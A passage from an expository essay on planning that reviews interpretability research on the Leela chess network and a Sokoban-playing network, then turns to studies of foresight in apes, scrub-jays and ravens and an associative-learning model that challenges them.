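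That might still count as comparing. A buyer who has two houses valued separately and takes the cheaper one has compared them, even though neither valuer knew about the other house. The experiment shows that Leela's choice of move can depend on the later moves of a line it doesn't play, which goes beyond recognising a single winning pattern. It doesn't show that Leela tries out lines one after another and drops the bad ones, as a search does. The evidence is also thin, since the groups Cruz reports in detail contain 36 to 111 puzzles, and Leela clearly preferred one of the two moves in at least half of the puzzles.

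Other observations favour recognition. None of the Lichess puzzles had two first moves that both led to checkmate in two with the sacrifice pattern, so Cruz made some by hand. Leela sometimes played neither checkmate, even in fairly simple positions. If it reliably worked through every short line, an unfamiliar arrangement should not matter much. But a network, like a person, can have a general method that works badly in strange positions.

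Cruz concludes that these methods can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns, and suggests testing it on chess with slightly different rules. If knights moved differently, for example, the links between moves would change. A memorised sacrifice would fail, while a network that had been told the new rule and could work out its consequences might find a new sacrifice. But Leela has no input for the rules. It learned them into its weights during training, so failing this test would show only that it can't apply a rule it has no way of knowing.

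### Solutions that the last layers replace

So far, the line Leela represents has also been the line it plays, because the researchers selected puzzles it solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; since revised) covers puzzles Leela gets wrong.

They first worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer, by setting to zero everything the later layers would add and passing the result through the network's usual final step. Even the early layers produced sensible preferences, such as favoring captures. In a tournament between these versions, the one that stopped after layer 10 was rated 1,082. The rating rose to 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer, and to 2,268 for the complete network.

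In some puzzles, the right move came out on top in the middle of the network and then lost its place. In one, the player to move can sacrifice the queen on f1 and give checkmate on the next turn. These are the probabilities of the sacrifice and of the queen's retreat to c8, which Leela preferred in the end:

| Stopping point | Queen sacrifice | Retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 7 | 53% | 0.02% |
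| After layer 11 | 60% | 0.06% |
| After layer 12 | 88% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 31% | 2.4% |
| Complete network | 6% | 37% |

Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. They found the same gap between the middle layers and the output in several other Leela networks.

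To check whether the look-ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments and got a similar pattern. The third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the single weight in the layer 12 head again mattered more than the rest of the head in 61.6% of cases. In the queen sacrifice, removing that weight cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles.

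These results describe the forgotten puzzles as a group, and a solution can appear in the middle layers for reasons other than look-ahead. In another puzzle, White can win Black's queen by first giving up a rook on g7. Leela gave this move 53% after its first layer, and the runner-up was another capture, so Leela probably favoured the move because it was a capture, not because it had calculated what would follow. Using a stricter measure, Sandmann and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that they could use for patching. In those where the right move still ranked first after layer 13, they removed the weight that carries the third move back to the first. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing a second, similar weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. They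 describe these figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. So look-ahead is present in most forgotten puzzles, but they have shown that the solution depended on it in only some of them.

### Steering against caution

To find out what pushes the solution aside, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's preferred moves tend to improve. They used the hand-written scoring terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, for things such as the safety of one's own king and the threats that each side is making. For a term c, a layer's preference is the change in c that its moves would bring about on average:

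Σₘ π(m) [ c(position after m) − c(position now) ],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose that a layer gives 0.8 to a move that makes the king safer by 10 points and 0.2 to one that makes it less safe by 30. Its preference for king safety is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

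They then steered Leela against this caution. For each term, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the complete network's preference for it, and pushed the activations along or against that direction. The biggest improvement came from steering at layer 13 to weaken Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, which let it solve 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, steering of this kind raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Steering along random directions had much less effect.

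This is good evidence that caution in the late layers has something to do with the errors, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers a solution already worked out. With the change, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the set of 10,000 that it had not solved at any layer, and the reported figures imply that these made up nearly half of the 519 newly solved puzzles. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so bolder play would solve more of them whether or not an earlier layer had found the solution. But the rate was much higher, at 62.4%, for puzzles that Leela had solved at some earlier layer, which suggests that the earlier solution does help. The change also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, and it would probably do more harm in ordinary games, where the safe move is more often right.

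The last layers improve Leela's play overall, adding about 600 rating points to the version that stops after layer 13. To test whether training had taught Leela to play the forgotten puzzles wrongly, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that provides its training targets on each one. The search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move on average, so Leela would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training. The researchers conclude that Leela learned a preference for safe moves, which helps it in most games but is a mistake in some rare positions.

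The complete engine can make up for the mistake by searching. At each step, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the total number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a factor that grows slowly. When the policy gives the right move a small P, the search takes longer to try it, but it usually finds the win if it has enough time.

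### Whether Leela had a plan to abandon

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela represents a winning line, and the representation has effects inside the network, but Leela plays a different move. Predicting its move from the represented line would therefore fail on every one of these puzzles. This is the clearest case so far of a network encoding future moves without those moves guiding its output.

Leela represented a winning line and played something else, but it isn't clear that it had planned to play that line. A cautious player may notice a winning queen sacrifice, consider it and decide against it without ever planning to play it. A man who decides at breakfast to take an umbrella and then goes out without it did have a plan, which he failed to carry out.

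Leela's estimate of who is winning gives some support to this second comparison. Besides the policy, the network has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the forgotten puzzles it gave the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones. So before the move, Leela's estimate didn't reflect the available win. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the right move, the figure rose to 75.6%. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated that position higher than the one after Leela's chosen move. In the puzzle with the rook on g7, it gave White a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 91% chance of losing after the king move that Leela chose.

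Another explanation for the low estimate is that the value head learned to predict the outcomes of Leela's own games. If Leela is unlikely to play the winning move, a low estimate is accurate. It may therefore be a prediction of Leela's own mistake and no evidence of whether the middle layers had treated the line as winning.

One could look for the difference by reading out the value estimate at each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the policy. If the estimated chance of winning rises with the probability of the sacrifice in the middle layers and then falls with it, Leela had something like a plan that its last layers suppressed. If the estimate never rises, Leela encoded the moves of a winning line without encoding that they win, so it had no plan.

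## Routes represented by a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have also looked inside a network that plays Sokoban. Unlike Leela, it didn't learn to imitate a search, has no opponent whose replies it must predict, and keeps information from one move to the next. Sokoban is a one-player puzzle in which the player walks around a grid of walls and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. The standard research levels have four boxes and four targets on an area of eight squares by eight.

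### Trained by reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sokoban-playing network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Each layer's activations are laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. The network carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue computation it began earlier.

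The network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.01 for each step. Training made a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. Nobody gave the network the rules, a simulator or solved examples. Researchers call this model-free training, but the term describes only what the designers supplied, and the network might still learn to represent the consequences of its moves.

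Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour because they didn't want a definition that would exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly. They tested whether their network could do what a planner should be able to do. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for a network built to simulate future moves. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while a smaller version did 33.5% worse. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

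When the player had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, even though it saw the same picture at each step. A simpler recurrent network without the board-like layout did not improve. A fixed table of responses would gain nothing from a second look at the same picture, so the network's answer must develop over several steps. But these results can't show whether the network is developing a route.

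### Two labels for every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network of this design and looked for routes in its activations. They gave every square two labels. The first is the direction the player will move when they next step onto the square, and the second is the direction the player will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. They could fill in the labels only after the level was over, by checking what the network did.

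They then trained probes to predict the labels during play. Each probe read the 32 activations for one square in one layer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board, since some of the future is easy to guess. For example, a box next to a target will probably go onto it. The probes on the activations did far better. This is a weak comparison, because a simple probe that looks at one square of a picture can't tell where the targets are, but it does show that the network had computed something about the future that a square's appearance doesn't reveal. Reading the surrounding squares as well hardly helped, so the network seems to store what will happen on a square in the activations for that square.

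When Bush and colleagues drew the push labels as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from particular boxes to particular targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another network of this design on levels chosen for their difficulty. Their probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Ma and Rui's probes on ordinary text, by comparison, were useless by eight tokens ahead.

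### How a route grows

Bush and colleagues read the labels after each tick at the start of a level to see how the routes form. Partial routes appeared at boxes and at targets, and several lengthened at once until they met. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the labels changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the routes for two boxes initially led to the same target, and one of the boxes could not reach any other. Before either box had been pushed there, the labels changed to a route that took the other box to a different target.

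Bush and colleagues chose these examples from levels they had designed to make the routes easy to see, and a series of decoded routes can't show why one replaced another. They also ran a more systematic test on levels where the player starts next to a box, which stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point at once but seals the corridor. They made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and gave the network between zero and five extra steps before its first move.

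| Length of corridor | Extra steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The network needed one more step for every four squares of corridor. We would expect this if a route had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push. The probes showed a route growing this way in examples with the longest corridor. At first the player's route went straight into the nearby box. Once the route from the far end reached the mouth of the corridor, the player's route changed so that the player moved the box out of the way.

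Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking the player in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the player stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. The decoded routes were also less accurate at the start of a circle than at matched moments in other levels (a score of 51% against 68%), and they improved faster during circles. The network therefore seems to delay when its route is unfinished, but it may not represent the route as unfinished. A learned tendency to circle when no push has a strong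 activation would produce the same behavior.

### What the weights do

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of this from the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers per square, giving 96 maps of the board, called channels. Twenty channels each represent pushes in a single direction. In a "right" channel, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right, and researchers can read this without a probe.

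A route starts when the picture of the board activates these channels around boxes and targets. Small sets of weights then extend it from square to square. If a box will go right from one square, it will next be on the square to the right, so one set of weights raises the channel's value there too. Another set extends the route backward from the target. Weights that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

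Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route through the same weights that extend it. The route fades until a different direction becomes stronger at an earlier junction. When two directions are active on one square, each reduces the other's value, and soon only the stronger one remains. The network also has separate channels for pushes more than about ten steps away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, it can store the later push in these channels until the earlier one is done.

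Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing values inside the network. In one large level, a route growing back from the target hit a wall, faded, and was replaced by one that worked. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the route did not fade, and the network tried to continue it through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at moments when a route was about to fade. It prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the long-range channels, but in only 49% in the short-range ones, where negative values also have other uses.

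The researchers also used the account to repair a failure. The network had trained on small boards, and on larger ones its activations shrank as a route got longer. It could solve simple zigzag levels only up to 15 squares wide. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its activations by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 squares. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained separately. Some behaviour remains unexplained, including what determines when the network switches between boxes and why a tiny change to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the route.

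### Making the network take the longer way

If the routes guide the player, changing a route should change what the player does. Bush and colleagues tested this in two types of level, 200 of each, where the network normally takes the shorter of two routes. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the player can walk a short or a long way to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route.

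To change the label on a square, they added the probe's weights for the label they wanted to the activations there:

g′(x,y) = g(x,y) + w(k),

where g(x,y) is the list of activations for the square and w(k) is the probe's list of weights for label k. They added "never" to squares on the short route, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The attempt succeeded only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

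| Layer changed | Agent-Shortcut, trained probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance of the short route could send the player the other way. Their success varied greatly from one random list to another. The trained probes still did much better at every layer, most clearly at the third.

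Bush and colleagues marked only the first step of the long route in the network's activations, and the network supplied the rest. After four moves, the decoded labels in their examples formed a continuous path along it. This is good evidence of means-selection, since the network found another way to the target when its representation of the usual way changed. The picture still showed that the short route was open, so the player was following the altered representation. When the researchers instead left the activations alone and added a wall across a planned route, the labels changed to go round it. A usable plan has to respond to where the walls are and also control the pushes.

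In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more demanding version on difficult levels. They changed a single square at a time, and only by as much as was needed to bring the probe's score for the new direction up to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the list of activations and p is the probe's weights for that direction. The box then went the new way in 49% of cases. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The network often resisted a change that would have pushed a box into a dead end.

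Changing the player's direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count, which seems to conflict with the Agent-Shortcut results. But Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the channels for the player's movement matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the player had to walk some way without pushing anything, so the method was more likely to work there.

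When Bush and colleagues stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better route. This resembles the correction that Bratman expected of someone who intends an outcome. But the researchers had changed only one square, and the activations for the other squares still represented the old route, which may have been enough to restore it. The tests with added walls are clearer evidence of correction, because the old route no longer worked. The network responded less reliably when the researchers removed a wall and opened a shorter route. The labels changed in three of their five examples.

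The network also relies on its stored route to solve levels. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that selected channels had carried over and had the network recompute it from a single view of the board. Erasing the 59 channels that represent routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

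### Compared with predicting the next word

The objection that Claude may only be predicting what a careful poet would write is weaker here, because the Sokoban network had no expert to imitate. It always had to continue from the position its own moves had produced, and if it pushed a box into a corner, it could no longer earn the 10 points for finishing. Chat models get some training of this kind, but it was the only training the Sokoban network had.

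The experiments show that the routes control the pushes, but the routes may be partly forecasts too. The network also learned to estimate its future reward, and information about where the boxes will go would help with that. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably makes this estimate by counting active squares in the route channels.

The network can also revise a route before acting on it because it overwrites its activations at every tick, whereas a language model can't overwrite its activations at a line break. Researchers can check a revised Sokoban route against the board, but it is often unclear whether a word in the middle of a line of verse helps set up the rhyme.

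These advantages come partly from the choice of game. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route, and the network's layout matches the board. The three papers that look inside the network are also not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all of them. However, the work covers several separately trained networks, and Bush and colleagues used a different training run from Taufeeque and colleagues.

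### Whether the target is a goal

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They could find no representation of a plan's value. Their 2025 work complicates this conclusion, since it found two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects the stronger one. They now say that the values in the route channels resemble an estimate of how good each push is.

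One experiment suggests that the network does not compare the lengths of routes. The researchers gave it a board with a route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set its activations so that both routes were two squares short of the target. The network took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it took the shorter one. The network tends to take the route that connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow at a limited speed. This works well for the reward, since every step carries a penalty, but the network doesn't seem to represent that penalty in its routes.

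Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. That claim requires the network to have a goal. Eight of its channels mainly mark where the targets are, but the targets are also visible in the picture it receives at every tick. A critic could say that a target is a part of the picture that starts a route, much as the lit key starts a pigeon's pecking. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed the network's representation of which target it would fill next, its behaviour changed accordingly in only 5% of cases, or 13% by the more generous count.

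Bush and colleagues argue that the network evaluates routes by whether they connect boxes to targets. As part of their evidence, they removed the player from some levels. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it could not move anything. This shows that the procedure is general, but it also fits the critic's view, because the routes could serve no purpose. In some of these levels, the network later lost the route altogether, and nobody has explained why.

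The comparison with the pigeon fails when a route is blocked. The pigeon kept pecking even when pecking made it lose the grain, but the network replaces a route blocked by a wall with another route to the same target. It also redirects a box when another box needs the target. The mark on a target square describes the present board, but a completed route ends with a box on that square, which is a future state. Because the network adjusts the route and its pushes to bring about that state, the route meets the definition of a goal representation.

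None of these experiments changes the value of a target. A system with a successor representation keeps a separate list of rewards, but researchers have found no such list in the Sokoban network, whose reward was fixed throughout training. To test whether a network represents a target's value, one could train it on levels with red and blue targets, where a signal on the board shows which colour currently earns a reward. If the signal changed after a route to a red target had formed, a network that represented the target's value should abandon that route and build one to a blue target. To imitate Adams and Dickinson's test on rats, the experimenter would have to change the value in a way that the network had never encountered with a half-finished route.

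## Apes, jays and ravens: providing for a later need

Many researchers credit an animal with foresight only if it can act now for a need it will have later. A man who has just eaten breakfast does this when he packs sandwiches for a long walk, because he knows he will be hungry by one o'clock. The rats that passed Adams and Dickinson's test didn't have to do this, since they were already hungry when they pressed the lever.

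They set this stricter standard because many animals seem to provide for the future without thinking about it. Suddendorf and Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight* (2007), point out that a hibernating animal may hoard food for the winter without ever having lived through one. Young scrub-jays hide all kinds of objects well before they start to retrieve them. In one experiment, the food that rats stored in certain parts of a maze was repeatedly spoiled or stolen. The rats learned to avoid those places when they went back for their food, but they kept storing food there.

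### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

The psychologists Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof proposed that nonhuman animals can't act to meet a need they don't currently feel. According to this *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, an animal that isn't thirsty can't imagine being thirsty, so it has no reason to store water.

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis made the hypothesis part of a broader theory in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (1997). They use "mental time travel" to mean the ability to relive past events and to imagine living through possible future ones. In their view, the two depend on each other, because memories supply the people, objects and events we use to imagine the future. Some people with amnesia who can't say what they did yesterday also can't say what they might do tomorrow, and children begin to answer both questions accurately at about age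 four.

Animals can't describe what they imagine, so Suddendorf and Corballis look for voluntary behaviour that solves a problem the animal will face later but does not face now. Experimenters also have to rule out chance, inborn tendencies, learned responses to cues, and general knowledge that involves no particular future event. The best evidence would come from animals that succeed in new situations and with several needs. For example, an experimenter could let an animal drink its fill, give it a chance to secure a drink for a later time when it will be thirsty, and then run similar tests with hunger and cold.

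Taken literally, the hypothesis is false, because any squirrel that buries a nut acts for a future need. Suddendorf and Corballis apply it only to flexible behaviour that isn't largely instinctive. This is reasonable, since burying nuts may take no more foresight than a bear needs to put on fat for winter. But the restriction also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the animals most likely to provide for a later need are the ones that store food, and a critic can always attribute their success to instinct.

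### Apes that kept their tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call studied apes, which don't store food in this way. According to Scientific American, the researchers trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a fruit treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools. The ape had to go to a waiting room, and the researchers cleared away whatever it left behind. An hour later it could return and use the apparatus if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

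The apes returned with a suitable tool in 7 of 16 trials on average. Their results varied widely, and one orangutan succeeded 15 times. This orangutan and the best bonobo also succeeded more often than expected by chance after a 14-hour delay. In a third experiment, the apes succeeded even when they could not see the apparatus while choosing a tool.

An ape might carry a tool because it associates the tool with grapes, without expecting to use it. To test this, Mulcahy and Call gave other apes a grape simply for coming back with the right tool. These apes did worse, which suggested that association wasn't enough. But Suddendorf and Corballis pointed out that two of the four apes in this control never brought the tool back, so they never had the chance to learn that it earned a grape. The other two did exactly as well as two of the apes in the first experiment. The comparison therefore can't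 rule out association.

Their other objection, that the apes presumably wanted grapes the whole time, would stand even if the control had worked. A hungry man who picks up a tin opener for a tin he will reach in an hour is providing for a later use, but he is already hungry. To count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the apes would have had to fetch the tool while they had no appetite for grapes. Call also cautioned in Science Update's *Ape Planning* (2006) that the result did not show that apes think about the future with the same depth and sophistication as humans.

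Later experiments provide better evidence against the objection about association than against the one about need. In 2015, *Apes produce tools for future use* tested chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos, which had limited time with a baited apparatus and so benefited from making tools beforehand. They needed eight tools in one condition, one in another and none in a third, and they made tools in advance mainly when they needed them. If they had merely liked having tools around, they would have made them in every condition.

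In another task, an ape has to keep a token and later exchange it with a person for food. Osvath and Persson (2013) showed in *Great apes can defer exchange* that chimpanzees and orangutans could do this after a considerable delay, although an earlier study had found that they could not. But they conceded that, after extensive training, the apes may have picked the token simply because it had often brought them food, and only later remembered that they had it.

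### Jays that went without breakfast

The year after the ape study, Caroline Raby and three colleagues at Cambridge, including Anthony Dickinson, who had worked on the rats, reported an experiment in which the animals weren't hungry when they had to act. They used western scrub-jays, which store food in the wild. According to Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007), eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one where they got breakfast and one where they didn't. They could eat freely for the rest of the day. The experimenters later gave them food to store in the evening, after they had eaten. The jays put more of it in the compartment where they had learned they would be hungry in the morning.

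In another experiment, each compartment provided a different food for breakfast. The jays stored more of each food in the compartment where they would not otherwise get it.

Science News' *Bird Plans* (2007) illustrates the standard with a cat at a mouse hole, which is already hunting and so is not planning a future hunt. The jays did better than the apes by this standard because they stored food when they weren't hungry. Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal cognition, called the jay result the first unambiguous example of planning in an animal.

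She nevertheless raised a doubt in her commentary on Suddendorf and Corballis's article. The experiment may have revealed a general ability, or a specialised, previously unknown kind of learning that works only for storing food. A jay following the rule "store food where it has been scarce" would put more in the compartment without breakfast. A jay following the more specific rule "store each food where that food has been scarce" would also pass the second experiment. Neither rule requires the jay to represent tomorrow morning, because both refer only to what has happened in each place.

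An experiment could distinguish foresight from a rule of storing food where it has been scarce by making past scarcity a poor guide to the next day. Suppose the jays first learn that a red light in the evening means they will spend the next morning in the left compartment, and a green light means the right one. Both compartments have been without breakfast equally often. A jay that follows the rule should divide its food evenly whatever the colour of the light, while one that anticipates the morning should store more where it is going to be. A jay that had often seen the lights might still have learned a separate rule for each colour, so the first evening it could store food would be the most informative test.

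In a commentary on the article, Raby and her colleagues objected that Suddendorf and Corballis hold animals to a different standard from people. Storing food may be typical of the species and develop predictably in young jays, but the same is true of language in children, which Suddendorf and Corballis treat as the clearest evidence of mental time travel. Most behaviour in any animal probably combines a predisposition with learning, so a trace of instinct can't be enough to disqualify it. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the jays' behaviour merely because it is typical of their species, but it doesn't answer the more specific suggestion that jays could make the same choices by following a rule about past scarcity.

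Later studies by Correia, Dickinson and Clayton in 2007, and by Cheke and Clayton in 2012, reported that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays store the food they will need later even when they currently want something different. This is evidence against the idea that current appetite controls what they store, but it still comes from birds that specialise in storing food.

### Ravens that passed up a small reward

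Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, addressed this criticism. Ravens store food too, but they are not habitual tool users, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The researchers tested five hand-raised ravens on tool use and bartering, with four birds in each task. In one task the birds dropped a stone into an apparatus to get a reward, and in the other they gave a person a bottle cap in exchange for food.

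The ravens first practised with five trials using the stone and 35 exchanges of the cap, and had the chance to learn that some other objects were useless. In the stone task the next day, they saw the baited apparatus but had no stone. An hour after it was removed, in a different place, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The apparatus was brought back 15 minutes later. The bartering task followed the same plan, except that a different person offered the tray, and at first the birds could choose from three trays in a row.

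Another version of the test also put a small piece of food on the tray. A raven could eat it at once, or take the stone or cap and get a better reward later. These are the choices in the order in which the experimenters ran the tests:

| Wait before use | Small reward also on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
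| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The birds always took the small reward when the tray held neither stone nor cap, so they did want it. They also mostly used what they had saved. In the test with the 17-hour wait, for example, they used the stone in 89% of trials and the cap in 96%.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think the ravens were planning. First, the ravens chose the right object the first time they faced each problem, in all eight cases, and went on to use it in six. A bird choosing at random among four objects would get all eight right about once in 65,000 tries, and it can't have formed a habit of solving a problem it has never met. Second, the ravens took the delay into account. They chose the small reward over the stone or cap about a quarter of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes, and never when they didn't have to wait.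 If the stone and cap had simply become attractive, the delay should have made no difference.

Critics, including Suddendorf, replied that the birds could have learned to do this by association. They had never chosen from that tray before, but they had practised with the caps 35 times, and every cap had brought food. So their first-trial choices should be compared with those of a trained bird that has no plan, not with random guessing.

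### A learner with no picture of the future

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, built such a bird as a computer simulation. His model has two kinds of memory. One stores a value v for each action in each situation. The other stores a value w for each situation, or for each object that the animal sees. Suppose the animal is in situation S, takes action B and finds itself in S′. If u is the inborn value of S′, the two memories change as follows:

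v(S,B) increases by α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S,B) ]

w(S) increases by α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

The number α sets the speed of learning. Food has a positive u, while a person or a bottle cap has none. But a person who has often appeared just before food gains a high w, and anything that leads to that person then gains value too. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*. Animal trainers use it when they click before giving food, so that the click itself becomes a reward.

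The animal chooses each available action with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value. When β is large, it nearly always takes the highest-valued action, and when β is zero, it chooses at random.

Consider a raven that takes a cap, meets a person, gives the cap and gets food. Lind gave the good food a value of 6, set α to 0.2 and β to 1, and started every action with a value of 1. Suppose also that the bird has tried each useless object five times without reward. Leaving out the small costs that Lind attached to actions, and the option of doing nothing, the arithmetic gives these values:

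| Exchanges so far | Value of seeing the person (w) | Value of taking the cap (v) | Chance of picking the cap over three useless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 | 62% |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.85 | 92% |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 99% |

After 35 exchanges, the real ravens took the cap 143 times out of 144. The simulated bird takes the cap because taking caps has a high value, so it needs no representation of the person who will come back in 15 minutes. Lind treats these values as long-term memories, so a wait of 17 hours makes little difference. A learner with only the first of the two equations comes to prefer the small reward, because taking the cap never produces food directly.

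Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of both the ape and the raven studies, with the same learning settings throughout. As in the real experiments, the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. They were almost perfect when they could use the object at once, but did worse when they had to pass up a small reward and wait. Lind's explanation is that an immediate test rewards every correct choice, whereas choices before a delay bring no food at the time. Kabadayi and Osvath had taken the same difference in real ravens as evidence that the birds were thinking about time.

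Lind's simulations don't match the data perfectly. The simulated ravens with caps almost never took the small reward, but the real ones did so about a quarter of the time. The simulated ravens also chose the stone less often than the real birds did, and Lind had to guess how much more the ravens liked the better food because nobody had measured it. In the ape study's control experiment, the two apes that attempted the task brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind concludes only that one can't rule out associative learning, and a simulation of this kind can't show more than that.

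The model may not capture all that animals do in such tasks. It stores the value of an action but not which outcome follows, so it would fail the devaluation test that Adams and Dickinson's rats passed. If rats can represent the outcomes of their actions, ravens probably can too, but that doesn't show that the ravens did so when choosing from the tray.

The same method would test the ravens directly. Once a raven had learned to exchange caps for food, the experimenter could make it dislike that food, with the caps and the person absent. The next day, a bird that behaves as Lind describes would still take the cap, while a bird that took caps to get that food would leave it. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, as studies of this kind do.

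In a 2018 reply to their critics, published before Lind's simulations, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal can't currently perceive, in an area for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his model fits this definition, although it can't imagine alternative outcomes or reorganise what it knows. Someone who claims that ravens plan would therefore need a stricter definition, for example one requiring that the bird's choice depend on what it expects to happen. The same argument has arisen over New Caledonian crows. Gruber and colleagues reported in 2019 that the crows could prepare for later steps of a tool problem that were out of sight, and Vonk (2019) replied that an associative account casts doubt on how far the data show that the crows represent future states.

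### Further demands on foresight

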